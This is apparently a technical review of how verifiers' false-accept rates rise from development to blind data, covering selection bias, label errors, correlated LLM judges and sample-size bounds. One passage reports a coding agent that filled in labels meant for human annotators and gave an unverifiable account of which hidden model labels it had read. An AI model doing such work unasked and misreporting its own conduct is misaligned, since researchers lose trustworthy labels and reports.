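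Hambardzumyan and colleagues doubted this explanation. They first let agents split the data in their own ways and report their own scores. The agents' average percentile rank among human entrants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of search had brought nothing. The researchers then fixed one split for all attempts, hid its labels, scored every attempt outside the agent's control, and kept another set for the final choice. The average rank rose to 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than its table does, 13.0 and 18.4 points.)

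Using a separate set for the final choice led to nearly the same test results as using the score that had guided the whole search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame the earlier decline on noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs in the scoring code, and not on memorised data. They add that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

The distinction matters less to someone who wants to quote the winning score. Keeping an attempt because its split was lucky is another case of the selection effect, which can occur without memorised data. A fixed split reduces the effect because the luck of the split then affects all attempts in much the same way.

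Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that the size of the problem also depends on how an agent searches. They compared the submission with the best validation score to the one with the best hidden test score. The submission with the best test score ranked 6.8 percentile points higher on average when the agent made many independent attempts over 24 hours, but only 1.9 points higher when it worked in one long session, presumably because the agent kept using the same validation procedure. When three agents worked in parallel and could message each other, the difference was 9.7 points on a smaller set of competitions.

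These figures measure how much better the choice of submission could have been, not how far any quoted score was from the truth. They also somewhat exaggerate the loss, because the submission with the best test score probably owes part of its lead to luck on the test. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure closer to what a reader of error rates needs, the absolute difference between a submission's validation improvement and its test improvement. Because the difference is absolute, it does not distinguish an overstatement from an understatement of the same size.

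### What protects a reused set, and whether verifiers have it

In one of the eight tasks that Bertran and colleagues used, the agent trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. This reward model is the closest thing to a verifier in these experiments. All four records from that task were reproducible, but the agent had 5,000 validation pairs and never read the reward model's errors. None of these studies tuned a verifier by reading its false accepts and writing rules against them, so applying their results to that kind of work is an inference that depends on how far four conditions hold.

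The number of items probably matters most. The old ImageNet set has 50,000 images, and the ordinary runs of Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation items each. For a FAR, only the wrong candidates count, and Sun's set of proofs had 10. By Li and Long's rule, 200 wrong candidates allow about five times as much selection bias as 5,000 items, and the 34 in the drone-logistics test allow about twelve times as much. Bertran and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which having more classes limits the damage from reuse. This would favour ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, over verifiers, which give only two verdicts.

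Similarity between successive versions of a prompt offers little protection when developers aim their changes at particular items. Mania and colleagues counted agreement among ImageNet classifiers as a protection, and successive versions of a prompt also usually agree on most candidates. In the illustration with the grader, the first and last versions agree on 182 of the 200 wrong solutions, or 91%, if the new rules cause no new false accepts. Yet the FAR on the 200 solutions fell from 10% to 1%, because the versions differ on exactly the 18 solutions that the team had read and written rules for.

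Some improvements to a verifier, such as switching to a stronger model or asking for a separate verdict on every step, can be described as briefly as the prompts in the reproduction experiment. If such a change lowers the development FAR, most of the gain should carry over to new items. The same can't be assumed for a list of exceptions drawn from observed false accepts, because the list grows with every error the team reads. With 200 wrong candidates instead of 5,000 items, the margin for a 32-token prompt widens from 20 percentage points to 98, which is too wide to guarantee anything. In principle, 13 tokens are enough to encode an accept or reject verdict for each of the 200. No developer would write such a code, but copying a false accept into the prompt as a worked example also gives the verifier the correct verdict for that item.

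The reproduction experiment could be adapted into a rough check for this. A colleague who has never seen the development set would build a new verifier from a few lines describing the original. If the new verifier has a much higher FAR on the same development set, the original's result probably depends partly on details of that set. The colleague may also have left out something useful, so a failure to reproduce the result would only be a reason to look closer. In the stress test, 6 of the 64 records that had not overfitted also failed to reproduce.

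The fourth condition is that feedback consists only of aggregate scores. The explorers in the ordinary runs saw scores but no individual items. In the search by Aggarwal and colleagues, the feedback was also a single number, but this gave no protection because there were only six models and the agent had their results. Developers of verifiers usually see individual items as well, because reading a false accept is the quickest way to find out what went wrong. They have the same access as the agents in the stress test but usually a different aim, since they want rules that also work on new candidates. The share *t* of the improvement that carries over measures how well they succeed, and results from image benchmarks or Kaggle cannot determine it for a particular verifier.

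## Finding the causes of a gap: one verifier measured on development and blind data

Developers can score the frozen verifier on a blind test set to find out how much of their improvement carried over. The total gap is the blind FAR minus the development FAR. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong solutions in development and 6% in the blind test, the total gap is 5 percentage points, but developers can't tell the cause from the gap alone. They may have tuned too closely to the development set, the new solutions may be harder to judge, some labels may be wrong, or chance may have skewed one of the two results.

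### Four causes and a check for each

Recht and colleagues split the drop on their rebuilt image sets into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and random sampling error. In the terms used for verifiers, these are the tuning gap, the population shift and chance. Their formula takes the labels as correct. Gold labels for proofs or contracts are often doubtful, so a verifier needs a fourth term:

total gap = tuning gap + effect of population shift + effect of wrong labels + chance

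| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance in either sample | Test whether the two error counts could come from one underlying rate |
| Population shift | Score an early, untuned version on both sets |
| Tuning | See whether the tuned version's FAR rises by more than the untuned version's |
| Wrong gold labels | Have the same people relabel both sets without seeing the verifier's decisions, then score again |

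Developers can prevent a systematic shift by drawing both sets at random from one pool and hiding one of them. Recht and colleagues wanted to use such a hidden set for their image study, but they knew of none for either benchmark. Rebuilding a set later is much less reliable, even from the same source. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later analysed the rebuilt ImageNet set and suggests that the drop in accuracy may come from a difference in how often labellers had selected the images as examples of their class. After correcting for this difference, the paper could no longer establish that a one-point gain in accuracy on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

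### Comparing the tuned version with an untuned one

An untuned version can't have overfitted to the development set, so any change in its FAR must come from the other causes. If those causes affect the tuned version equally, subtracting one change from the other leaves the tuning gap:

estimated tuning gap = (blind FAR − development FAR, tuned) − (blind FAR − development FAR, untuned)

Suppose the grader's first version accepts 10% of wrong solutions in development and 12% in the blind test, while the final version accepts 1% and 6%. The first version's increase suggests that the new solutions added 2 points. The final version's rate rose by 5 points, and the other 3 seem to come from tuning.

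When there are many versions to test, the same idea means comparing earlier models with later ones, as Recht and colleagues did for images. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) made this comparison on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. New scores plotted against old ones followed a straight line, whereas overfitting would have made the plot flatten at the top.

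The comparison can fail when a shift in the data lowers the tuned version's score but not the untuned version's. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents labelled flights from 2006 and had them improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers tested the results on a million other flights from 2006 and a million from 2007. The score was the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148 for 2006 and 0.7175 for 2007, so the later year didn't appear to be harder. The improved programs that followed the data rules beat it by an average of 0.0280 for 2006, but only 0.0092 for 2007.

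By the formula, this loss of two-thirds of the gain would count as a tuning gap. But the agents had never seen the 2006 flights used for scoring, so they couldn't have overfitted to those flights. Their changes seem to have suited 2006 flights in general. The study didn't test why the gain shrank.

### A gate that decides when to delete a stored fact

An assistant with long-term memory has to decide when a new remark makes a stored fact obsolete. If a user who once mentioned a blue sedan later talks about a silver hatchback, the hatchback could be a replacement or a second car. Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, evaluated a gate that makes this decision. The gate uses Jev, a commercial model that returns a score between 0 and 1, and deletes the stored fact if the score is at least 0.5.

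Each proposed deletion is a candidate, in the terms used for other verifiers. A deletion is correct only if the remark establishes the change. The remark must concern the same subject, attribute and scope as the stored fact, and must assert a current or completed state incompatible with it. If an annotator needs an extra assumption to conclude that the fact has changed, the change is only suggested, and deleting the fact is a false accept. The FAR in this study is the share of suggested changes that lead to a deletion.

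Remarks that leave the stored fact intact are also wrong candidates, but they are much easier to reject. In the blind test, the best version of the gate deleted a fact for 11 of 41 suggested changes (a FAR of 26.8%) but for only 1 of 115 of these easier remarks. Combining the two groups would give a FAR of 7.7%, which mostly reflects how many easy items the set contains.

Chen and Le used STALE, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark is meant to invalidate an earlier one. They left out the scenarios from their pilot work and split the rest into a development set, a test set and a sealed "vault". The test set had 179 pairs of remarks that STALE counts as changes, but only 72 met the stricter definition of an established change.

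On the test set, the gate deleted facts for 38 of 97 suggested changes, or 39.2%. It deleted nothing for 141 remarks from the same conversation that left the stored fact intact. Chen and Le also tried a version that chose between "established", "suggested" and "no change". This lowered the FAR to 15.5%, but it also reduced the share of established changes the gate caught by 15.3 percentage points, more than the 10-point limit they had set in advance. Raising the original gate's threshold to 0.65 produced almost the same tradeoff, so the third option seems to have worked only as a stricter threshold.

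The researchers then compared 26 combinations of method and threshold on the development set to find the one that caught the most established changes while keeping the FAR at or below 15%. One method asked Jev a separate question for each of the definition's five conditions, and it deleted almost nothing. Its question about scope mentioned the time frame, which differs in every change.

The winner was a cascade that kept a fact if Jev's score was below 0.3, deleted it if the score was at least 0.9, and passed everything in between to Claude Sonnet 5. Chen and Le ran the cascade once on the vault, along with Jev alone at a threshold of 0.7.

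| Version | Development FAR | Vault FAR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev at 0.5, untuned | 12/31 (38.7%) | 18/41 (43.9%) | +5.2 |
| Jev at 0.7 | 3/31 (9.7%) | 11/41 (26.8%) | +17.2 |
| Cascade, the winner | 2/31 (6.5%) | 11/41 (26.8%) | +20.4 |

In the vault, the raised threshold did as well as the cascade. Both also caught 19 of the 20 established changes. In development, the cascade had caught 17 of 18 and the raised threshold only 14. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which used Jev to grade work against a rubric, also found that cascades gained little. The language models in that study repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

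### Could the difference be chance?

The cascade made 13 false accepts on 72 items. Fisher's exact test takes those 13 errors as given and asks how often a random division of the items would put two or fewer of them among the 31 development items. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the probability is

[C(41, 13) + 31 × C(41, 12) + C(31, 2) × C(41, 11)] / C(72, 13) = 2.4%

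Including equally unlikely results in the other direction raises the probability to 3.2%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap for a version fixed in advance, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Combining the 95% intervals for the two rates gives a range of about 2 to 36 percentage points.

However, Chen and Le chose the cascade from 26 versions because it did well on these 31 items, and that selection effect counts as part of the tuning gap.

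The development result was also too weak to support the 15% target. With 2 errors among 31 items, the 95% upper bound on the FAR is 18.9%. Chen and Le point out that the cascade would have failed a rule requiring the bound to meet the target, and that two errors would have been acceptable only with at least 40 items. The 18.9% bound also doesn't account for the choice among 26 versions. Correcting for all 26 with the union bound raises it to about 29%, above the rate in the vault.

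### What the untuned gate suggests

The untuned gate's FAR rose by 5.2 points and the cascade's by 20.4, so by the formula, tuning accounts for about 15 points of the cascade's rise. Among 31 development items, the cascade avoided a net 10 of the untuned gate's false accepts, an improvement of 32.3 points. Among 41 vault items, it avoided 7, an improvement of 17.1 points. On these figures, a little over half of the improvement carried over to the vault.

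This estimate is rough, partly because the samples are small. Its standard error is at least 10 points, and the 95% interval includes zero. It also depends on the assumption that a shift adds the same number of points to a high FAR as to a low one. If a shift instead multiplies the odds of a false accept, the one that raised the untuned gate's FAR from 38.7% to 43.9% would raise the cascade's only from 6.5% to 7.9%, leaving about 19 points attributable to tuning.

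The results at a threshold of 0.7 give reason to doubt that tuning explains so much. This version differs from the untuned gate in a single number, which leaves little room for overfitting, yet its FAR rose by 12 points more than the untuned gate's. On the 97 suggested changes in the test set, its FAR was 11.3%, close to the 9.7% in development. Chen and Le had seen summary results from the test set before this round of development, but their selection rule used only the development data. If the threshold had suited only the 31 development items, the FAR should have risen sharply on the test set too, but it did so only in the vault.

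At 0.7, the gate also missed fewer established changes in the vault (1 of 20) than in development (4 of 18). Overfitting doesn't explain this improvement. Jev's scores seem to have been higher in the vault for both established and suggested changes, which could be due to a population shift, different labelling or chance.

The untuned gate's results show little of this difference because it accepts everything scoring 0.5 or higher. In development, 9 of the 12 suggested changes it accepted scored below 0.7, compared with 7 of 18 in the vault. If a bad change's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the outcome stays the same at the lower threshold but becomes a false accept at the higher one. As with the flight-delay programs, a shift can hurt a tuned version far more than the untuned one.

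According to Chen and Le, selection on a small development set explains the part of the gap that labels don't. Selection probably contributed, but the test-set result makes it doubtful that selection accounts for most of the 15 points. The cascade made only one fewer error on the development set than the raised threshold did, so there is little evidence that the cascade overfitted much more.

### What the labels changed

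The two sets also had different kinds of gold labels. In development, the label was the majority vote of three language-model annotators: two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. In the vault, a person recruited by Chen and Le labelled all 37 items that at least one of the models had called an established change.

When Chen and Le scored the same vault decisions against the models' majority vote, the cascade's FAR was 7/37, or 18.9%, instead of 11/41. (The match with the upper bound on the development result is a coincidence.) The change of labels therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 20-point gap. For the remaining gap, between 2/31 and 7/37, Fisher's test gives a 12% probability of so few development errors, so chance alone becomes a plausible explanation once both sets use the same kind of label.

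Wrong labels can make a verifier look either better or worse. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that label errors unrelated to the classifier's own errors commonly make it look less accurate than it is, while strongly related errors do the opposite. Chen and Le express this as an exact identity. Let *S* be the verifier's decision, *G* the gold label and *H* the true verdict, each of which is either "delete" or "keep". Then

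P(*S* ≠ *G*) = P(*S* ≠ *H*) + P(*G* ≠ *H*) − 2 P(*S* ≠ *H* and *G* ≠ *H*)

The proof relies on there being only two possible verdicts. If the verifier and the gold label are both wrong, they must agree, so the scoring counts no error. It counts an error exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. Adding the verifier's errors to the gold label's errors includes each shared error twice, so the formula subtracts the shared errors twice to remove them.

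Chen and Le applied the identity to 27 vault items on which the cascade had consulted Claude Sonnet 5 and for which they had the recruited annotator's label. They treated that label as the true verdict and the models' majority vote as the gold label:

| Claude Sonnet 5 | Majority label | Items | Counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 13 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Yes |
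| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | No |

Sonnet was wrong on 10 items and the majority on 11, with 7 in common. Scoring Sonnet against the majority therefore gives 10 + 11 − 14 = 7 errors instead of 10. In nine of its 10 errors, Sonnet accepted a deletion that the annotator would have rejected, so the errors hidden by agreement with the majority were mostly false accepts.

The identity also implies that the measured error is too low exactly when the verifier shares more than half of the gold label's errors. Here it shared 7 of 11. If the errors had been independent, about 4 would have been shared, and the measured error count would have been about 13, which is too high.

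Shared errors are common when one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Using more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

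In Chen and Le's study, the cascade sent 39 vault items to Sonnet, which agreed with one of the Claude annotators on 35 of them but with the other, Claude Sonnet 5 itself, on only 26. A shared model family is therefore not a complete explanation. Chen and Le did not test why the agreement differed.

The development labels were probably unreliable as well. On the test set, one author checked 20 items on which GPT-6 Astra had cast the deciding vote and overturned the majority on 8. In development, 8 of the 31 suggested changes depended on the same kind of vote, and nobody checked them. Even the count of two development errors for the cascade is therefore uncertain.

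### How far to trust the human labels

Chen and Le call their vault analysis exploratory partly because of problems in collecting the human labels. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra first filled in labels for the 37 vault items and 31 test items on the pages meant for human annotators. The pages also contained the three models' labels, hidden behind a button. The agent reported that it had read the models' labels for the test items but not for the vault items, which Chen and Le could not verify. Chen and Le discarded the agent's labels, and one of them relabelled all 68 items. The recruited annotator then labelled the items on a page without model labels and confirmed that they had not used AI tools.

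This person's decisions to delete or keep matched the agent's discarded decisions in all 68 cases, with a median time of 6 seconds per item. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra matched an author's decisions on only 29 of 41 other items. The labels may still be correct, but with agreement this close, the seven shared errors could be either real mistakes by the Claude models or the result of human labels biased towards GPT-6 Astra's reading. Chen and Le conclude that only an annotator independent of both model families could determine which.

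The study also covers only one version of Jev and one English benchmark, which has no unused scenarios left for another blind test. Independent labels for both the vault and the development set would still help, because researchers could then compare all three versions of the gate under the same labels.

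## How far false-accept rates rise on blind data

No reliable general figure exists for how much a verifier's false-accept rate (FAR) rises on blind data. Few studies give the same verifier's rate on both development data and new data, and the three compared here disagree widely. The FAR of the cascade that Chen and Le tested on stored memories rose by 20.4 percentage points. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, measured a rise of 0.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the labels, for a verifier that checks scientific programs. The results of Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, imply a fall of 1.8 points for a citation checker.

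| Verifier | Tuning | Development FAR (95% interval) | FAR on new data (95% interval) | Change in points | Change for untuned verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory gate, cascade | Best of 26 versions | 2/31, 6.5% (0.8–21.4%) | 11/41, 26.8% (14.2–42.9%) | +20.4 | +5.2 |
| Scientific-software verifier, preset labels | Tolerances and checks adjusted on the development cases | 0/28,808, 0% (0–0.01%) | 3/800, 0.4% (0.1–1.1%) | +0.4 | Not measured |
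| The same verifier, human labels on the new data | As above | As above | 2/100, 2.0% (0.2–7.0%) | +2.0 | Not measured |
| Citation checker | Developed alongside the benchmark | 109/606, 18.0% (15–21%) | 84/519, 16.2% (13–20%) | −1.8 | −0.7 and +0.7 |

The intervals allow for chance, but not for wrong labels or related candidates. Averaging these changes would mean little, because each study's new data differed from its development data in a different way. Chen and Le had sealed their second set. Li, Shi and colleagues generated new kinds of errors after freezing the verifier, while Kim and colleagues used a second public set that they had built the same way as the first.

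### A frozen verifier for scientific software

Li, Shi and colleagues turn existing scientific programs into training tasks for language-model agents. An agent sees a program's outputs for a few inputs and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares the results with the original's. Two correct programs may round a number differently or describe the same shape with different triangles, so the verifier allows a tolerance for numbers and compares shapes separately instead of requiring identical files.

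To develop the verifier, the researchers altered correct outputs in known ways. This gave them 7,065 outputs that were still acceptable and 28,808 that were wrong, for example because a value had changed or the output belonged to a different input. They used the results to set tolerances for audio and geographical data and to tighten the shape comparison. The adjusted verifier classified all 35,873 outputs correctly.

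Taken at face value, zero errors on 28,808 wrong outputs give a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the false-accept rate. But in 9,260 of these outputs, the researchers had shifted a number by 1.01 to 10 times the verifier's tolerance, and the verifier rejects any such output unless its code has a bug. These cases can show that the code applies the tolerance correctly, but not that the tolerance is right.

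To test the frozen verifier, the researchers piloted a new generator of altered outputs on 100 tasks, froze the generator, and then applied it to 100 other tasks. The generator introduced wrong units and inconsistencies between fields, spliced together outputs from different runs, and distorted shapes in further ways. The verifier accepted 3 of the 800 wrong outputs. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for the false-accept rate, 0.08%, is several times the upper bound from development, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

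The remaining possible explanations are tuning and the new kinds of error. Their effects can't be separated as they could be with the untuned memory gate, because there are no results for an earlier version of the verifier on both sets. The developers were probably familiar with the tasks, since the development cases covered the whole collection, and only the alterations were new.

The three errors appear to come from the new alterations. Two were circuit results that were off by one unit, which was within the tolerance. Development testing counted any number within the tolerance as correct, so no amount of it could have exposed such an error. The third was a sheared shape.

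Li, Shi and colleagues also had people review 200 of the outputs blind, one supposedly correct and one supposedly wrong from each task. After the two reviewers settled their disagreements, their labels differed from the preset ones on 4 of the 200. By the human labels, the verifier accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs, compared with 3 of 800 by the preset labels. If the labels had stayed the same, a random 100 of the 800 wrong outputs would have included at least two of the three false accepts only about 4% of the time. The relabelling therefore probably contributed to the higher rate, though the interval around that rate, 0.2 to 7.0%, includes the lower one.

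False rejects also rose, from 0 of 7,065 in development to 6 of 400, or 1.5%, by the preset labels. All six were among the 24 correct shapes in the new data, and all failed a check on how well two surfaces cover each other. The developers had made this check stricter to catch wrong shapes. The change may have lowered the false-accept rate but also caused rejections of correct shapes of a kind they had not tried.

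A rise of 0.4 percentage points may hardly matter to someone who filters training data, but a developer who had quoted the 0.01% bound would have understated the false-accept rate more than 30-fold.

### Citation checkers with and without tuning

Language models sometimes invent references or attach wrong details to real papers. HALLMARK is a benchmark for tools that detect such citations. Its public development set has 606 bad citations and 513 genuine ones, and its public test set has 519 bad and 312 genuine. Most of the bad citations are real records that the researchers altered, for instance by swapping the authors or changing a word or two in the title. No bad citation in one set comes from a paper that appears as a genuine entry in the other.

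Kim and colleagues also wrote one of the tools they test, bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that looks up citations in several databases. They leave it out of their rankings because they developed it alongside the benchmark and its stages partly mirror the benchmark's checks. For comparison, twelve language models judged the citations from a single fixed prompt, without tuning.

The false-accept rate of bibtex-updater, the share of bad citations it passes as genuine, fell from 18.0% on the development set (109 of 606) to 16.2% on the test set (84 of 519). A change this small could easily be due to chance. The count of 84 is derived from two published test-set figures. The tool wrongly flagged 8.0% of the genuine citations, or 25, and its F1 score, which combines the share of bad citations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.889. No other count of missed citations fits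 both figures.

The same calculation gives almost constant FARs for the two untuned models with the highest F1 scores. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 9.4% to about 10.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 8.4% to about 7.7%. The FAR of bibtex-updater was higher than both models' on both sets, but it did not rise from the first set to the second.

The false rejects show no tuning effect either. bibtex-updater's FRR rose by 2.9 points, from 5.1% to 8.0%. For eleven of the twelve untuned models, the change ranged from −0.4 to +8.2 points, with a median of +2.6. The twelfth, DeepSeek-R1, gave no usable answer for 180 of the 831 test citations because of technical errors. The genuine citations in the test set were apparently a little harder for most tools. With sets of this size, chance alone could also move bibtex-updater's rate by about 3.6 points in either direction.

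This comparison could show that a tool had overfitted to particular citations, but not how much bibtex-updater gains from sharing its checks with the benchmark, because both sets contain the same 14 types of bad citation. HALLMARK also has a hidden set, but 109 of the 244 bad citations in it are altered versions of papers that appear as genuine entries in the public sets. Kim and colleagues therefore treat it as a test of new alterations to partly familiar papers.

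How undecided cases are scored affects the FAR far more than the choice of set does. On the development set, bibtex-updater reaches no verdict on about 14% of the citations, which are scored as accepted. By the published rates, roughly 105 of its 109 misses were undecided. Leaving out the undecided citations lowers the FAR from 18.0% to 0.8%. A developer who counted them in one set but not in the other could therefore find a 17-point gap even if the verifier behaved the same on both.

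A verifier's error rate can also change between two runs on the same data. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine development citations in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Kim and colleagues attribute this to drift in the model that the provider serves under the same name. None of the eleven untuned models with usable results changed by more than these 8.2 points between the development and blind sets. If a developer measures the development rate in spring and the blind rate in autumn, drift may account for part of the gap, even if nobody has changed the prompt or the threshold.

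Rewording the prompt had an even larger effect. Across four wordings tested on 150 development citations, each model's false-reject rate varied by 10 to 37 points, though the models' ranking barely changed. Choosing the best of several wordings can therefore produce a large selection effect. Even after automatic prompt optimisation, the smaller models still flagged too many genuine citations.

New data can lower the FAR while making the verifier less useful. On a further set of citations, mostly to papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's FAR fell from 16.3% to 4.1%, but its FRR rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. The FAR fell because the model rejected more citations, both good and bad. Its training data ended in September 2024, and it tended to flag any paper it didn't recognise.

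### Results in other measures

Other studies tested a verifier on new data, but their results can't be expressed as a change in the false-accept rate. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to tell from the internal state of a small language model, Gemma 4 E2B, whether its answers were correct. He had the model answer 100 questions about French cooking, then fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to its internal state at the end of each answer.

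In cross-validation, the probe reached an AUC of 0.683. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. On answers to 193 new prompts, the AUC fell to 0.516. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.58 to 0.79 for the first result and 0.43 to 0.61 for the second. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

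Sadasivan treats the two sets as samples from the same distribution. That assumption is doubtful because a different language model wrote the new prompts, and the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5%. The AUC doesn't depend directly on that share, but harder questions may lead to different kinds of mistakes.

The first result may also have been lucky. When Sadasivan used a different scoring method to label the first 100 answers for factual accuracy, the cross-validated AUC was only 0.533, and the same probe method scored 0.480 on the new prompts. No long series of revisions preceded the failure, so the small sample, the labels or the changed questions may explain more of it than repeated tuning does.

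Wahi's code-quality judge matched the reference score on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 28 of all 54. The first version of its prompt matched 25 of the 54, so six rounds of work added only three matches on the full set. This comparison is only a partial control. Wahi doesn't give the first version's score on the 15 tuning directories, so we can't tell how much of the high agreement there came from tuning. Rewriting the scoring instructions in four of the rounds brought no improvement. Agreement rose only in the last round, when the judge had to write out its reasoning before giving a score.

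A low false-reject rate can be misleading on its own, as a clinical example shows. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges that compare a medical note with the consultation transcript. They removed facts from some notes and left others complete. GEPA, an automatic optimiser, produced one of the prompts, which makes the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note.

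With this prompt, the judge wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes but passed 63.1% of the notes with a missing fact. The researchers' own pipeline, which checks each fact in a separate step, wrongly flagged only 2.7% of the complete notes but passed 75.4% of those with a missing fact. In most of the other designs they tried, new wording, voting and prompt optimisation changed how readily the judge flagged notes without making it usefully better at finding omissions.

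The two pairs of rates come from an evaluation set of 112 consultations. Fox and colleagues used 65 of these in their main search for better prompts and kept the other 47 away from every optimiser. The rates for the whole set are therefore neither purely development nor purely blind results.

### What makes a large gap likely

A small number of wrong candidates is a warning sign. The memory gate had 31 in development, so one more or one fewer error would have changed its FAR by 3.2 points. By Li and Long's rule, the same search can produce over four times as much selection bias on 31 wrong candidates as on the 606 in HALLMARK. The smallest development set had the largest gap, but the three verifiers differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence for the rule.

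The evidence for the effect of the number of tuning rounds is more indirect. None of the three studies measured the FAR on new data after different amounts of tuning, so they can't show how quickly the gap grows. The worst-case bounds predict growth, and the gap did grow in the search by Aggarwal and colleagues, but that search included only six models.

Writing a rule or an example for each observed false accept seems most likely to cause a large gap, but none of the three comparisons tests this practice. Chen and Le chose among methods and thresholds, Li, Shi and colleagues adjusted tolerances and general checks, and the citation checker relies on database lookups. The small changes for the citation checker and the scientific-software verifier are therefore no reason to expect a small gap for a grader whose prompt has had an exception added for each mistake.

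New kinds of error can raise the FAR even without any overfitting. If a share *s* of the wrong candidates in the blind set contain errors of a kind that was absent from development, then

blind FAR = (1 − *s*) × FAR on familiar kinds + *s* × FAR on new kinds

Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong candidates of the kinds seen in development and 40% of those of a new kind. If the new kind makes up a tenth of the wrong candidates in the blind set, the blind false-accept rate is 4.9%, almost five times the development rate.

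Differences of this size between kinds of error are realistic. Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a flawed note lower than the complete version of the same note, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower for 79 to 94% of notes with added or altered content, but for only 50 to 63% of notes with an omission. Developers who tested such a judge only on added or altered content would not have learned how many omissions it misses. None of the thresholds the researchers had set on their benchmark carried over to real notes from commercial products.

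## Building a blind test set that can support the claim

A verifier's FAR applies only to the kinds of wrong candidates it was measured on. The clinical judges, for example, caught altered facts but missed omissions. Developers should therefore write down the claim they want to make before they collect any data. For the grader of mathematical solutions, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, the frozen grader accepts at most 5% of the wrong solutions a named generator produces for undergraduate competition problems.

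The description of the generator should include its model, its prompt and any checks it runs before submitting a solution. If the generator changes later, the developers need a new claim. They must also decide whether a partly correct solution counts as wrong and how to score a candidate when the verifier gives no verdict. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, settled such questions before they opened their main test data. They tested a frozen verifier that looks for unsupported claims in answers such as coding assistants' reports. They did not allow a response to be excluded because of its length, its class or the result, and they kept unreadable verdicts in the record without retrying them.

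### How many wrong candidates the claim needs

Suppose the verifier accepts none of the *n* wrong candidates in the test. If its true FAR is *p* and the candidates are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sun's agent accepted none of 10 invalid proofs, so the upper bound on its false acceptance rate is 26%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests, where finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%.

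The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this to tests with some false accepts. If the verifier accepts *x* of *n* wrong candidates, the bound *U* is the rate at which *x* or fewer false accepts would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *U*^*i* (1 − *U*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0 to *x*

For the drone-logistics verifier, with one false accept among 34 wrong candidates, the bound is 13%, compared with a measured rate of 2.9%.

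*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which uses the bound for language-model judges, gives a short proof that it holds at the stated confidence. The bound can fall below the true FAR only if the verifier makes so few false accepts that a count that low has less than a 5% chance at its true FAR. This happens in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true FAR is. A verifier with a true FAR above 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a verifier that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough.

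The developers can now choose how many false accepts to allow and calculate how many wrong candidates they need:

| False accepts allowed | Wrong candidates needed to certify 5% | Chance that a verifier with a true FAR of 2% passes | Wrong candidates needed to certify 1% | Chance that a verifier with a true FAR of 0.4% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 | 44% |
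| 2 | 124 | 55% | 628 | 54% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% | 1,182 | 80% |

All of these plans are equally strict with a bad verifier. The smallest takes the least work, but a good verifier will probably fail it. A verifier with a true FAR of 2% is well within the 5% limit, yet it has a 70% chance of making at least one false accept on 59 wrong solutions. With 234 wrong solutions and up to six false accepts allowed, it has about an 80% chance of passing.

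Certifying a false-accept rate below 1% takes about five times as many wrong candidates as certifying one below 5%, and certifying one below 0.1% takes about 3,000 even if the verifier accepts none of them. The largest of the eight safety test suites reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* has 2,100 prompts.

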